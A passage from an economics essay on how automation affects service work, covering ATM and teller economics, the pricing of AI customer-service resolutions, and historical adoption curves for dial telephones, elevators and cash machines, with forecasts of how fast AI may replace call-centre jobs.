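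ATMs didn't necessarily make banks cheaper to run, because customers who could get cash at any time withdrew it more often. A customer who took out $200 from a teller twice a month cost the bank $2.14, by Gemini's figures. If that customer switched to taking out $50 from a machine eight times a month, the bank would spend $2.16, but the customer would carry less cash and wouldn't have to queue for a teller.

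Banks also had to pay for shared networks and more elaborate machines. According to the Boston Fed, Federal Reserve economists Allen Berger and Loretta Mester found that banks' profits had risen in the years before 1999, as had their costs per unit of output. One interpretation is that banks offered better services and customers paid for them. *Productivity and computers in Canadian banking*, a study of one bank's records from 1974 to 1987, found some productivity growth from computers but concluded that many of the benefits had gone to customers. The study is limited evidence because it covers only one bank and includes computers of all kinds.

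A bank that moved early could keep more of the gain. BayBanks, in New England, put cash machines in many places away from its branches and advertised them heavily. By 1990 more than 90% of its customers carried cards, compared with 65% nationally, and it had gained market share. Once every bank had machines, no bank got much of an advantage from them, so competition passed more of the benefit to customers.

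### Fees, hours and teller pay

Most people who use their own bank's machines get the longer hours free. In 2011, 92% of transactions at machines owned by banks and similar institutions carried no surcharge, according to government figures cited by ATM Marketplace. Bankrate's *How much are ATM fees?* puts the average charge for using another owner's machine at $4.86 in 2025, of which $3.22 goes to the machine's operator and $1.64 to the customer's own bank. Someone who paid this every week would spend about $253 a year.

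When customers used an ATM their bank did not own, their bank paid the machine's owner. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank ATMs and ATM Surcharges* (2005) put this payment at 30 to 40 cents per transaction, with another 3 to 8 cents for the network. Until 1996, two major networks banned owners from also surcharging the customer, according to the Boston Fed. The customer's bank kept paying the owner after the ban ended.

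The $4.86 fee and the 27-cent transaction figure are not comparable, so the difference between them does not measure profit. A machine in a small shop may serve few customers a day, and its owner has to pay rent and keep it stocked with cash. In GAO's *Automated Teller Machines*, a report from the US government's audit office, most of the independent operators surveyed said costs per machine had risen over five years while revenue per machine had fallen. Their answers may not be typical of the industry.

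The surcharges also paid for more machines by making them profitable in new places. Economists Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found that the added convenience was worth more to customers in big cities than the fees they paid, according to UC Davis' *ATM Fees Actually Benefit Urban Customers, Study Finds*. Customers in a small town whose only machine belonged to another bank may have fared worse.

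There is little evidence that tellers shared in the gains. When Vance used tellers as a hopeful example, he said they had "pretty good wages relative to other folks in the economy". In 2025 the median teller earned slightly less than the median customer service representative or office clerk, though more than the median shop salesperson. Neither Vance nor Oks compares tellers' pay with that of similar workers since the 1970s, which would be necessary to show that cash machines raised it. Selling loans and credit cards may have raised some tellers' earnings, but if a bank gave its best salespeople a different job title, their higher pay would not be counted in the figures for tellers.

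### What an AI answer saves

Averages cause the same problem when a company compares the price of an AI answer with the cost of an employee's. The call centre described earlier receives 600 routine two-minute calls and 400 difficult eight-minute calls a day. Median pay at American business support firms, which include outsourced call centres, was $17.68 an hour in 2025. If taxes, benefits and equipment add 40%, an agent costs about $24.75 an hour. If agents spend 45 minutes of each hour with customers, each minute of conversation costs 55 cents.

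The average call lasts 4.4 minutes and costs $2.42, but the AI takes the routine calls, which cost only $1.10 each. If it resolves all 600 routine calls in a day, it replaces $660 of labour. Many vendors charge for each resolution, and the price determines how the $660 is divided between the vendor and the buyer. The prices in this table are illustrative.

| Price per resolved call | Vendor receives per day | Company saves per day |
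|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $150 | $510 |
| 50 cents | $300 | $360 |
| $1.00 | $600 | $60 |
| $1.50 | $900 | −$240 |

At a price of $1 a call, a manager who used the average cost of a call would expect to save $852 a day, but would actually save $60. Even that assumes the AI resolves all 600 calls. If it resolves 480 and passes on the other 120, and each of those takes an employee an extra half-minute because the caller is annoyed or has to start again, the saving falls to $15. This would be so-so automation, because it would remove about a fifth of the centre's work and save almost nothing. At 25 cents a call, the same software would save $375 even with these failures, and would be a good investment.

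Low wages make so-so automation more likely. If an offshore call centre could handle a routine call for 37 cents, a third of the American cost, switching to AI at 50 cents a call would lose the company money. Acemoglu and Restrepo make the general point that automation raises productivity more where labour is scarce and expensive. An AI vendor will have to charge much less to replace offshore workers than to replace American ones.

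If running the AI costs 10 cents a call, a vendor charging $1 makes 90 cents before paying its engineers and sales staff. Other vendors would have a strong reason to charge less, and companies can usually change software more easily than Bell's subscribers could change telephone companies. But a vendor whose system is adapted to a company's policies and connected to its records may be expensive to replace, and could keep its prices high for longer.

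### Who is gaining from AI so far

Vendors' revenue has grown much faster than the evidence that their customers are saving money. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Fin's owners have agreed to sell it to Salesforce for about $3.6 billion, or $120,000 for each of its 30,000 business customers. The price presumably reflects what Salesforce expects to earn from those customers, but competition could make the earnings lower.

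Some AI companies, however, are spending more than they take in. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported strong revenue growth but negative free cash flow, the cash left after investment (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), a $1 trillion bet by large technology companies may pay off only if productivity nearly triples. If vendors are selling AI for less than it costs them, their investors are funding part of what customers save, and prices may rise later.

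There is little direct evidence on the profits of companies that use AI for customer service. Klarna, Salesforce and Lunar have mostly publicised how many conversations their systems handle, which doesn't measure what they save after paying for the software. Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts show that an expected saving may not exist.

Lower consumer prices would be hard to detect even if companies passed on all their savings. If customer service makes up 2% of a shop's costs and AI cuts that by a quarter, the shop can lower its prices by 0.5%, which ordinary price changes would easily hide. AI has meanwhile pushed some prices up. Carollo and colleagues find increases in industries that supply data centres, such as memory chips.

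Customers may gain more from shorter waits. If the 600 routine callers in the example used to wait four minutes and the AI answers at once, they save a total of 40 hours a day. At $20 an hour that is worth $800, more than all the labour the AI replaced. But if the company cuts so many staff that the 400 callers with difficult problems wait six minutes longer, those callers lose as much time as the others save, and the company's accounts record neither the gain nor the loss.

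The available figures on customers' time are encouraging but incomplete. Klarna and Alibaba both reported shorter chats, but Alibaba's customers rated theirs lower, so at least some of them disliked the faster service. Customers also do unpaid work when they search a help page or rephrase a question before giving up, and a resolution rate can include these failed attempts as successes.

The remaining employees don't seem to have gained much, since the studies of pay in the United States and Denmark found little effect. Agents with high turnover and few unions are not in a strong position to ask for a share.

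### Jason Furman's estimate for the whole economy

The largest measurable effects of AI on the American economy still come from building data centres and from the stock market. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, he estimated that GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

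The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and their computers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, so foreign equipment makers have received much of the money. Furman also notes that interest rates rise to offset the extra demand, which holds back housing and other construction.

These estimates measure extra spending and leave out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he suggested AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, and that perhaps 10% of firms had achieved large gains. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagreed and attributed none of the recent growth to AI. Carollo and colleagues also think most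 of the recent improvement comes from causes that predate generative AI.

Shareholders have done much better than one would expect from these productivity figures. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. These gains depend on the future profits investors expect. Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year if the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared.

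## Forecasting the replacement of human-facing work

Share prices partly reflect a forecast of how much work AI will take over, and how soon. People made similar forecasts about the dial telephone and the cash machine, and enough time has passed to check them.

### What past forecasters got wrong

In 1940 Rose Sullivan warned a Congressional committee that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in "a few years", according to Feigenbaum and Gross's study of AT&T. Her prediction was reasonable, because the share of Bell telephones with dials had risen from 32% to 60% in ten years, but the last Bell exchange did not convert to dial until 1978.

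Sullivan predicted the direction of the change correctly but overestimated its speed. Most of the exchanges still to convert were small, so a machine saved less money there, and the war soon stopped nearly all installation. Arlington, Massachusetts, did not convert until May 1955. The Arlington Historical Society's *May 1, 1955* attributes the delay to a backlog left by the war and an exchange building that was too small for the new switch. Sullivan could not have known how long the war would delay installation, but unsuitable buildings were a predictable problem.

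Forecasts about bank tellers were wrong in a different way. MX (2020), a banking software company, says experts in the early 1970s believed cash machines would replace tellers, and it quotes a 1973 *New York Times* article that put the figure at "up to 75 percent." The quotation is too short to show whether this meant 75% of tellers or of their work. The *New York Daily News* called the teller "a vestige of a past era" after Chase Manhattan opened a bank in Grand Central Terminal with machines in place of tellers.

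The number of American tellers instead doubled between 1970 and 2010, according to Marketplace's *Happy birthday ATMs* (2017). The 1973 forecast may have been nearly right if it was about routine withdrawals and deposits, but it was wrong about jobs because banks opened more branches and gave tellers other work.

Later forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated the job losses. Online and mobile banking were already common when Brookings argued that tellers would probably keep working alongside cash machines because they had done so for so long. MX was closer in 2020, when it predicted that new technology would reduce the number of tellers, but it cited an official forecast of only a 12% fall by 2028. Employers cut 20% of teller jobs between 2020 and 2023.

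Forecasts for the whole economy have a similar record. Quartz's *The optimist's guide to the robot apocalypse* reports that in 1964 a group of economists warned President Lyndon Johnson that machines would soon take over service jobs. In 2013 researchers at Oxford estimated that almost half of American jobs were likely to be automated within a decade or two, while the consultancy McKinsey later concluded that only 5% of occupations could be automated completely. Much of that difference arose because the Oxford researchers estimated whether machines would take over an entire occupation, while McKinsey estimated how much of each occupation machines could do.

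The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) argues that mid-century forecasters overestimated the speed of change because they extrapolated from anecdotes and brief trends. They also worried more about unemployment during slumps. The public debate had largely ended by the time automation began to eliminate many industrial jobs, after the recession of 1973–74. The earlier failed predictions may have left people less prepared for these losses.

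### How long earlier changes took

| Technology | Working version | First use by the main employers | Half adopted | Employment in the job peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones | 1889 | 1919 | about 1936 | late 1940s |
| Driverless elevators in groups | 1925 | about 1950 | about 1966 | about 1950 |
| Cash machines | 1967 | 1969 | about 1996 | 2007 |
| Speech recognition for operator calls | 1989 | 1992 | by 1994, as planned | before 1989 |

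The main employers here are the Bell companies, owners of busy office buildings, American banks and AT&T. AT&T's *100 years ago* dates the first Bell dial service to 8 November 1919. Dialling counts as "half adopted" when half of Bell's telephones used it, and cash machines when banks had half as many as in 2015. Nobody counted driverless elevators, so their half-adopted date is when the number of elevator operators had fallen to half its 1950 level. The date for speech recognition comes from AT&T's plan.

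In the first three cases, employment in the job kept rising for 25 to 60 years after someone built a working machine. The exception is speech recognition, the only one of the four that was mainly software. It needed no new equipment in customers' homes and took over only part of the operator's work.

Early counts of cash machines differ. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1976) reported about 4,000 machines at some 1,000 institutions, with roughly the same number on order, whereas Oks's figures imply about 7,000 a year earlier. The bank's estimate is probably better because it was made at the time. By early 1981 there were still only about 20,000 machines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Depositors banking on machines*. The number then rose from 10% to 90% of its 2015 level between roughly 1983 and 2004.

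### Fitting a curve to the Bell System

The S-curve introduced earlier gives a rough way to turn a few adoption figures into a forecast. If every telephone eventually gets a dial, the share with dials in year $t$ is

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $t_0$ is the year in which the share reaches half and $k$ is the speed. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k(t - t_0)$$

so two observations are enough to find both unknowns. The left side is −0.754 for Bell's 32% in 1930 and 0.405 for its 60% in 1940. It rose by 1.159 in ten years, so $k$ is about 0.116 and $t_0$ is about 1936.5. Going from 10% to 90% takes

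$$\frac{2\ln 9}{k} \approx 38 \text{ years}$$

| Year | Share on the curve | Actual share of Bell telephones |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 13% | 2% |
| 1951 | 84% | just over 77% |
| 1978 | 99% | 100% |

The 1951 figure comes from *1951* (The Inventions of Men, 2012), which reports nearly 29 million automatic telephones in the Bell System. The curve is about seven points too high for 1951, largely because of the war, and much too high for 1920.

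The error in 1920 matters more to a forecaster because it shows that the speed changed. The next table shows what people would have forecast at three dates by fitting the same curve to the two latest figures.

| Figures used | Time from 10% to 90% | Year Bell reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 and 1930 | 14 years | 1939 |
| 1930 and 1940 | 38 years | 1955 |
| 1940 and 1951 | 60 years | about 1965 |

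Someone who fitted the curve in 1930 would have expected 90% of telephones to have dials by 1939, but the true share was under 60%. Bell had started with large cities, where dialling saved the most, and the Depression and the war then slowed the conversion. The available figures for conversational AI also come mainly from large companies and from firms that sell the software. If those companies have the most to gain, their experience will overstate how fast the rest of the economy is adopting it.

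### Why Bell's speed does not apply to software

Bell's 38-year transition shows how fast one company could replace telephones, wire exchanges and put up buildings during a period that included a depression and a war. A company that buys an AI system doesn't have to do any of that work. Its customers already have telephones and internet access, and the vendor can serve thousands of companies from the same data centres.

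Software also changes after a company installs it. A telephone switch from 1925 worked much the same way until someone replaced it, but a vendor can give all its customers a better language model in a day. A company that adopted a poor chatbot in 2023 may therefore have a good one now without having decided again to adopt one.

Small companies could adopt conversational AI late, as small telephone exchanges did with automatic switching, unless setup becomes much cheaper. Vendors that charge for each resolved enquiry may prevent this delay, because a small company pays them very little at the start. But somebody still has to connect the system to the company's records and write down rules that employees may know only from experience. This work costs nearly as much for a company with 500 enquiries a month as for one with 5,000.

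The Bell curve is therefore more useful as a warning about extrapolation than as a timetable. The same formula with a different $k$ might describe AI in customer service well, but a forecaster would need several years of comparable figures to estimate $k$. Resolution rates are unsuitable because they measure use rather than adoption.

### The case for slow diffusion

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. Their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that readers who were won over by disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, may have misunderstood the thesis.

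Better models might do little to speed up the change. Suppose a company needs one year to get a good enough model, one to turn it into a product, two for staff and customers to learn to use it, and six to reorganise its records, rules and departments. If progress in AI cuts the first two steps to almost nothing, the total falls only from ten years to about eight.

The telephone is one of many examples of slow reorganisation. Rinehart describes the tractor, which dates from the 1890s but spread through the American Wheat Belt only in the 1920s and the Corn Belt in the 1930s. Factories did not switch to electric power in large numbers until after 1914–17. Feigenbaum and Gross recount that when the US tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it also had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices.

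Feigenbaum and Gross also mention technologies that spread quickly, such as antibiotics and, where it suited local conditions, hybrid seed corn. Doctors and farmers adopted these quickly because they didn't have to change much else about how they worked. The argument for slow diffusion is therefore strongest where a company must reorganise to benefit from a technology, and applying it to customer service requires evidence that companies must reorganise there.

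The best current evidence for slow diffusion is that AI has improved greatly without an obvious effect on total employment. But employment responds late. In all three historical cases, it still looked strong while the machines that would eventually reduce it were in use.

### The case for fast replacement

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

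| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
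| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd also estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, shortened its forecasts again in November 2026 and now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

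If that happens, AI could do much of the reorganisation that slowed earlier technologies. Strowger's switch could not rewire an exchange or compile a new directory, but an AI that writes software can connect a refund system to a stock database and read years of past conversations to work out the rules that staff follow. The six years of reorganisation in the example above might therefore shrink along with the other steps. This possibility is the best reply to the slow-diffusion argument, because it challenges the assumption that better models speed up only the early steps.

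However, forecasters were most wrong about AI's test scores and much less wrong about the economy. FrontierMath scores were about three times Todd's forecast, while AI's share of work tasks was about 1.4 times what most people expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue is the most persuasive figure for customer service because it shows that people are paying for AI, but most of that revenue comes from other uses.

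Some of the remaining delays are also hard to shorten with intelligence. A manager has to decide how large a refund the AI may issue and accept the blame if the decision goes wrong. The company might take a year to approve a refund policy that an AI could draft in seconds. Contracts with outside call centres have to run out.

### The case for a delay followed by a sudden fall

Oks thinks the gap between what AI can do and its economic effects will probably close faster than it did for electricity or steam, because AI can think and act for itself. But he doesn't expect mass job losses soon. In his view, job losses depend on whether people working with AI produce more than AI alone, and they usually do, because existing companies have so many procedures designed around people. Jobs disappear when a new way of getting the service makes those procedures unnecessary.

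Tellers, his main example, kept their jobs through decades of cash machines and lost many of them after banking moved to phones. Mobile banking spread faster than cash machines had, even though it was a bigger change for customers. One reason must be that customers bought the phones themselves, for other purposes, so banks did not have to install anything.

For customer service, the equivalent might be an AI assistant that belongs to the customer. A person with a leaking kettle could tell her assistant to get a refund, and it could deal directly with the shop's computer. She might also ask a general chatbot how to fix the leak and never contact the shop. New companies could design their products and records for such assistants and hire hardly any service staff. None of this has happened on a scale that shows up in employment figures, so this is still a guess about which channel comes next.

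The decline of elevator operators suggests that employment can fall suddenly once a machine can do everything the employee did, even if customers don't switch to another channel. If conversational AI reaches that point, call centres could lose jobs quickly while little else about them changes.

The main weakness of this position is that almost any evidence seems to fit it. A forecaster can describe every year of stable employment as part of the delay. To make the position testable, the forecaster has to name the new channel in advance and say how far it must spread before jobs start to fall.

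### How closely customer service resembles a telephone exchange

Telephone switching was unusually interdependent with the rest of AT&T's business. Feigenbaum and Gross map it alongside 14 other parts of the business, from handsets and payphones to billing and regulators, and switching has the most connections. Customer service also has many, because a complaint can involve deliveries, payments, stock and legal obligations. But the employee who answers the complaint often only reads records that other departments keep.

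The larger difference is that a company can automate customer service a little at a time. An exchange had to convert all its subscribers at once, because a telephone without a dial was useless with an automatic switch. A shop can let AI answer questions about delivery dates while employees handle refunds, then let the AI handle refunds too a year later. If the AI fails, it can pass the customer to a person. In the model used earlier to explain AT&T's delay, the penalty for mixing people and machines should therefore be small for simple questions and larger for requests that change several records.

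Feigenbaum and Gross mention a distinction that the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb draw between "point solutions" and "system solutions". A point solution, such as software that detects card fraud, can be added to an existing business, while a system solution brings benefits only if the company redesigns the business around it. An AI that looks up an order is close to a point solution, while one with authority to settle any complaint is closer to a system solution.

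Competition is another difference, though its effect is uncertain. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that more competition would have slowed AT&T down, and they cite a study in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to buy fuel-efficient kilns. A company with a smaller market share has less output to spread the cost over. That reasoning is weaker for a service priced per resolution, because the buyer has much less to recover.

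People in the 1920s had to learn to dial, whereas customers today have used chat windows and voice menus for years. This familiarity may help conversational AI less than it seems, because many customers have also learned to distrust these systems.

### Whether other jobs will absorb the next cohort

The most reassuring finding about telephone operators is that young women found other work after a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross think this result applies fairly widely, and they point out that local operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs at risk today are likely to. A labour market that adjusted to such an abrupt loss should adjust more easily to a gradual one.

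The dial could connect calls, but it could not type letters or schedule a doctor's appointments, so the secretarial jobs that many young women took were safe from it. Conversational AI can do part of nearly every office job. Customer service representatives held about 2% of American jobs in 2023, similar to the share of young women's jobs that a cutover to dial service eliminated in a city. Office and administrative workers as a whole, including customer service, held about 12%. If AI reduces hiring across the entire group, it would affect about six times as many jobs as a reduction in customer service alone, and the office jobs that displaced workers usually move into would shrink at the same time.

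Feigenbaum and Gross wrote in early 2024 that few specific uses of AI or robots would affect as large a group as telephone operators. Customer service could be one of those few. As in the Depression, the effect on school-leavers may depend as much on the state of the economy as on the technology.

New kinds of work will probably appear, but nobody can list them in advance. Quartz reports that about a third of the jobs created in the United States over 25 years barely existed at the start. Ethan Pollack, an economist at the Aspen Institute, told Quartz he worries that the next disruption may arrive before workers have recovered from the last. The telephone record cannot show whether he is right, because Bell spread its cutovers over almost 60 years and workers in one city had finished adjusting before Bell automated the next.

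### Petrol stations, travel agents and supermarket checkouts

Telephone operators, elevator operators and bank tellers are a biased sample, because historians rarely study jobs that machines changed only a little. A fairer sample would include every service job for which someone once demonstrated a machine, even if the machine failed. No list of these jobs seems to exist, but three less-studied jobs offer a partial check.

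Self-service replaced petrol attendants fairly quickly. In 1964 a shop in Westminster, Colorado, installed a device that let a clerk inside switch on the pumps so drivers could fill their own tanks. Self-service became common in the 1970s, and by the 2000s few American stations employed attendants. Little else at a station had to change. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek studied American stations between 1977 and 1992 and found that those with self-service had about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable stations without it. The reduction was that small partly because, until pumps could read cards, someone still had to take the money.

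New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, and its stations still employ attendants. Oregon lifted a similar ban statewide in 2023. New Jersey's neighbouring states had the same technology, so the law alone preserved the attendants' jobs. A legal right to speak to a person could likewise preserve some customer service jobs, but only as many as the law required.

Travel agents lost work through a channel shift. Their employment in the United States fell by roughly half between 2000 and the mid-2010s, as travellers booked online and airlines stopped paying most commissions. Brookings contrasts them with tellers, whose numbers held up for much longer, possibly because a traveller could complete the whole purchase on a website, while a bank customer in 2005 often still had a cheque to deposit. If so, a channel shift starts to remove jobs once customers can do all their common tasks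 through the new channel.

Supermarket checkouts fit the slow view better. Shops have had self-checkout machines since the 1980s, yet the United States still had more than three million cashiers in 2023. Customers can usually choose a staffed till, employees have to watch the machines, and theft has led several chains, including Dollar General, to remove some of the machines. But official forecasters expect large losses of cashier jobs over the next ten years.

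The famous cases look less exceptional beside these, but the speed of replacement varied. Petrol stations changed within about 15 years of a working device, while supermarkets have not finished changing after 40 years. The amount of work left for an employee seems to explain more of this difference than the date of the invention.

### Forecasts by type of work

A single forecast for "customer service" would hide these differences, so it makes sense to divide the work by what the employee has to do. The dates below assume that AI keeps improving but people still make the main decisions about how companies operate. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, most of these dates are too late.

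| Type of work | Closest past case | Forecast | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an answer | Collect calls at AT&T | AI handles most of it at large companies by about 2028 | The records are already on a computer |
| Changing an account or order | Dial telephones | AI handles most of it by the early to mid-2030s, sooner at new companies | Companies connect their systems and accept the cost of errors |
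| Settling disputes and calming people | Tellers after cash machines | People do most of it until at least 2030 | Customers can still reach a person |
| Persuading people to keep a promise | None | Very uncertain | People feel bound by promises to a machine |
| Being there in person | Subway elevator attendants | People keep the work while customers keep coming | No new channel replaces the visit |

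The forecast for requests to look things up is the most secure, because companies have automated them since the 1980s and the remaining obstacle was mainly language. The forecast for account changes is much less secure, because it assumes that connecting old systems takes years, and AI that writes software may already be making that false.

Even the most secure forecast implies a smaller loss of jobs than it seems to. In the imaginary call centre described earlier, routine calls were 60% of calls but only 27% of the work. If AI took all of them over five years and nothing else changed, staff would fall by about 6% a year ($0.73^{1/5} \approx 0.94$). American employers cut customer service jobs at a similar rate, 5% a year, between 2023 and 2025, although AI probably caused only part of those cuts.

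The number of elevator operators fell by 7% a year in the 1960s, and the number of full-time tellers fell by just under 6% a year between 2010 and 2022. The number of tellers fell faster than 10% a year only during the pandemic. If customer service jobs fell by more than 10% a year for three years without a recession or a pandemic, the decline would be faster than any in the national figures for these occupations.

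### What would favour each position

Employment figures alone cannot settle the argument. The number of service employees a company needs is roughly

$$L = \frac{N\,q\,(1 - r)\,h}{H}$$

where $N$ is the number of customers, $q$ is how many enquiries each makes in a year, $r$ is the share that AI resolves, $h$ is the hours an employee spends on each of the others, and $H$ is the hours an employee can spend with customers in a year. The table uses a company with a million customers and 1,200 hours per employee.

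| | Enquiries per customer | Resolved by AI | Hours per remaining enquiry | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 40% | 0.10 | 150 |
| Slow diffusion | 3 | 55% | 0.12 | 135 |
| Fast replacement | 3 | 90% | 0.20 | 50 |
| Channel shift | 1 | 40% | 0.10 | 50 |

Fast replacement and channel shift both leave the company with 50 employees. Under fast replacement, this is because the AI resolves nearly every request, while under channel shift it is because customers have mostly stopped asking for help.

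Slow diffusion would look more likely if companies that adopted AI in 2024 still had most of their service staff in 2028 and resolution rates had stopped rising. Long and expensive projects to connect AI to company records would also suggest slow diffusion, especially if newer models did not shorten them.

Evidence of fast replacement would include rising resolution rates at ordinary companies, with a problem counted as resolved only if the customer did not return with it through any channel. Small companies would also catch up with large ones within a few years, unlike the small exchanges in the Bell System. Companies would stop filling vacancies for staff who handle account changes and disputes, as well as for those who answer simple questions.

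In a channel shift, the number of enquiries per customer would fall before staff numbers did. The shift can happen within a few years, as it did with directory enquiries in Connecticut. Companies seldom publish how many enquiries they receive, so outsiders might notice the shift only after jobs had started to disappear.
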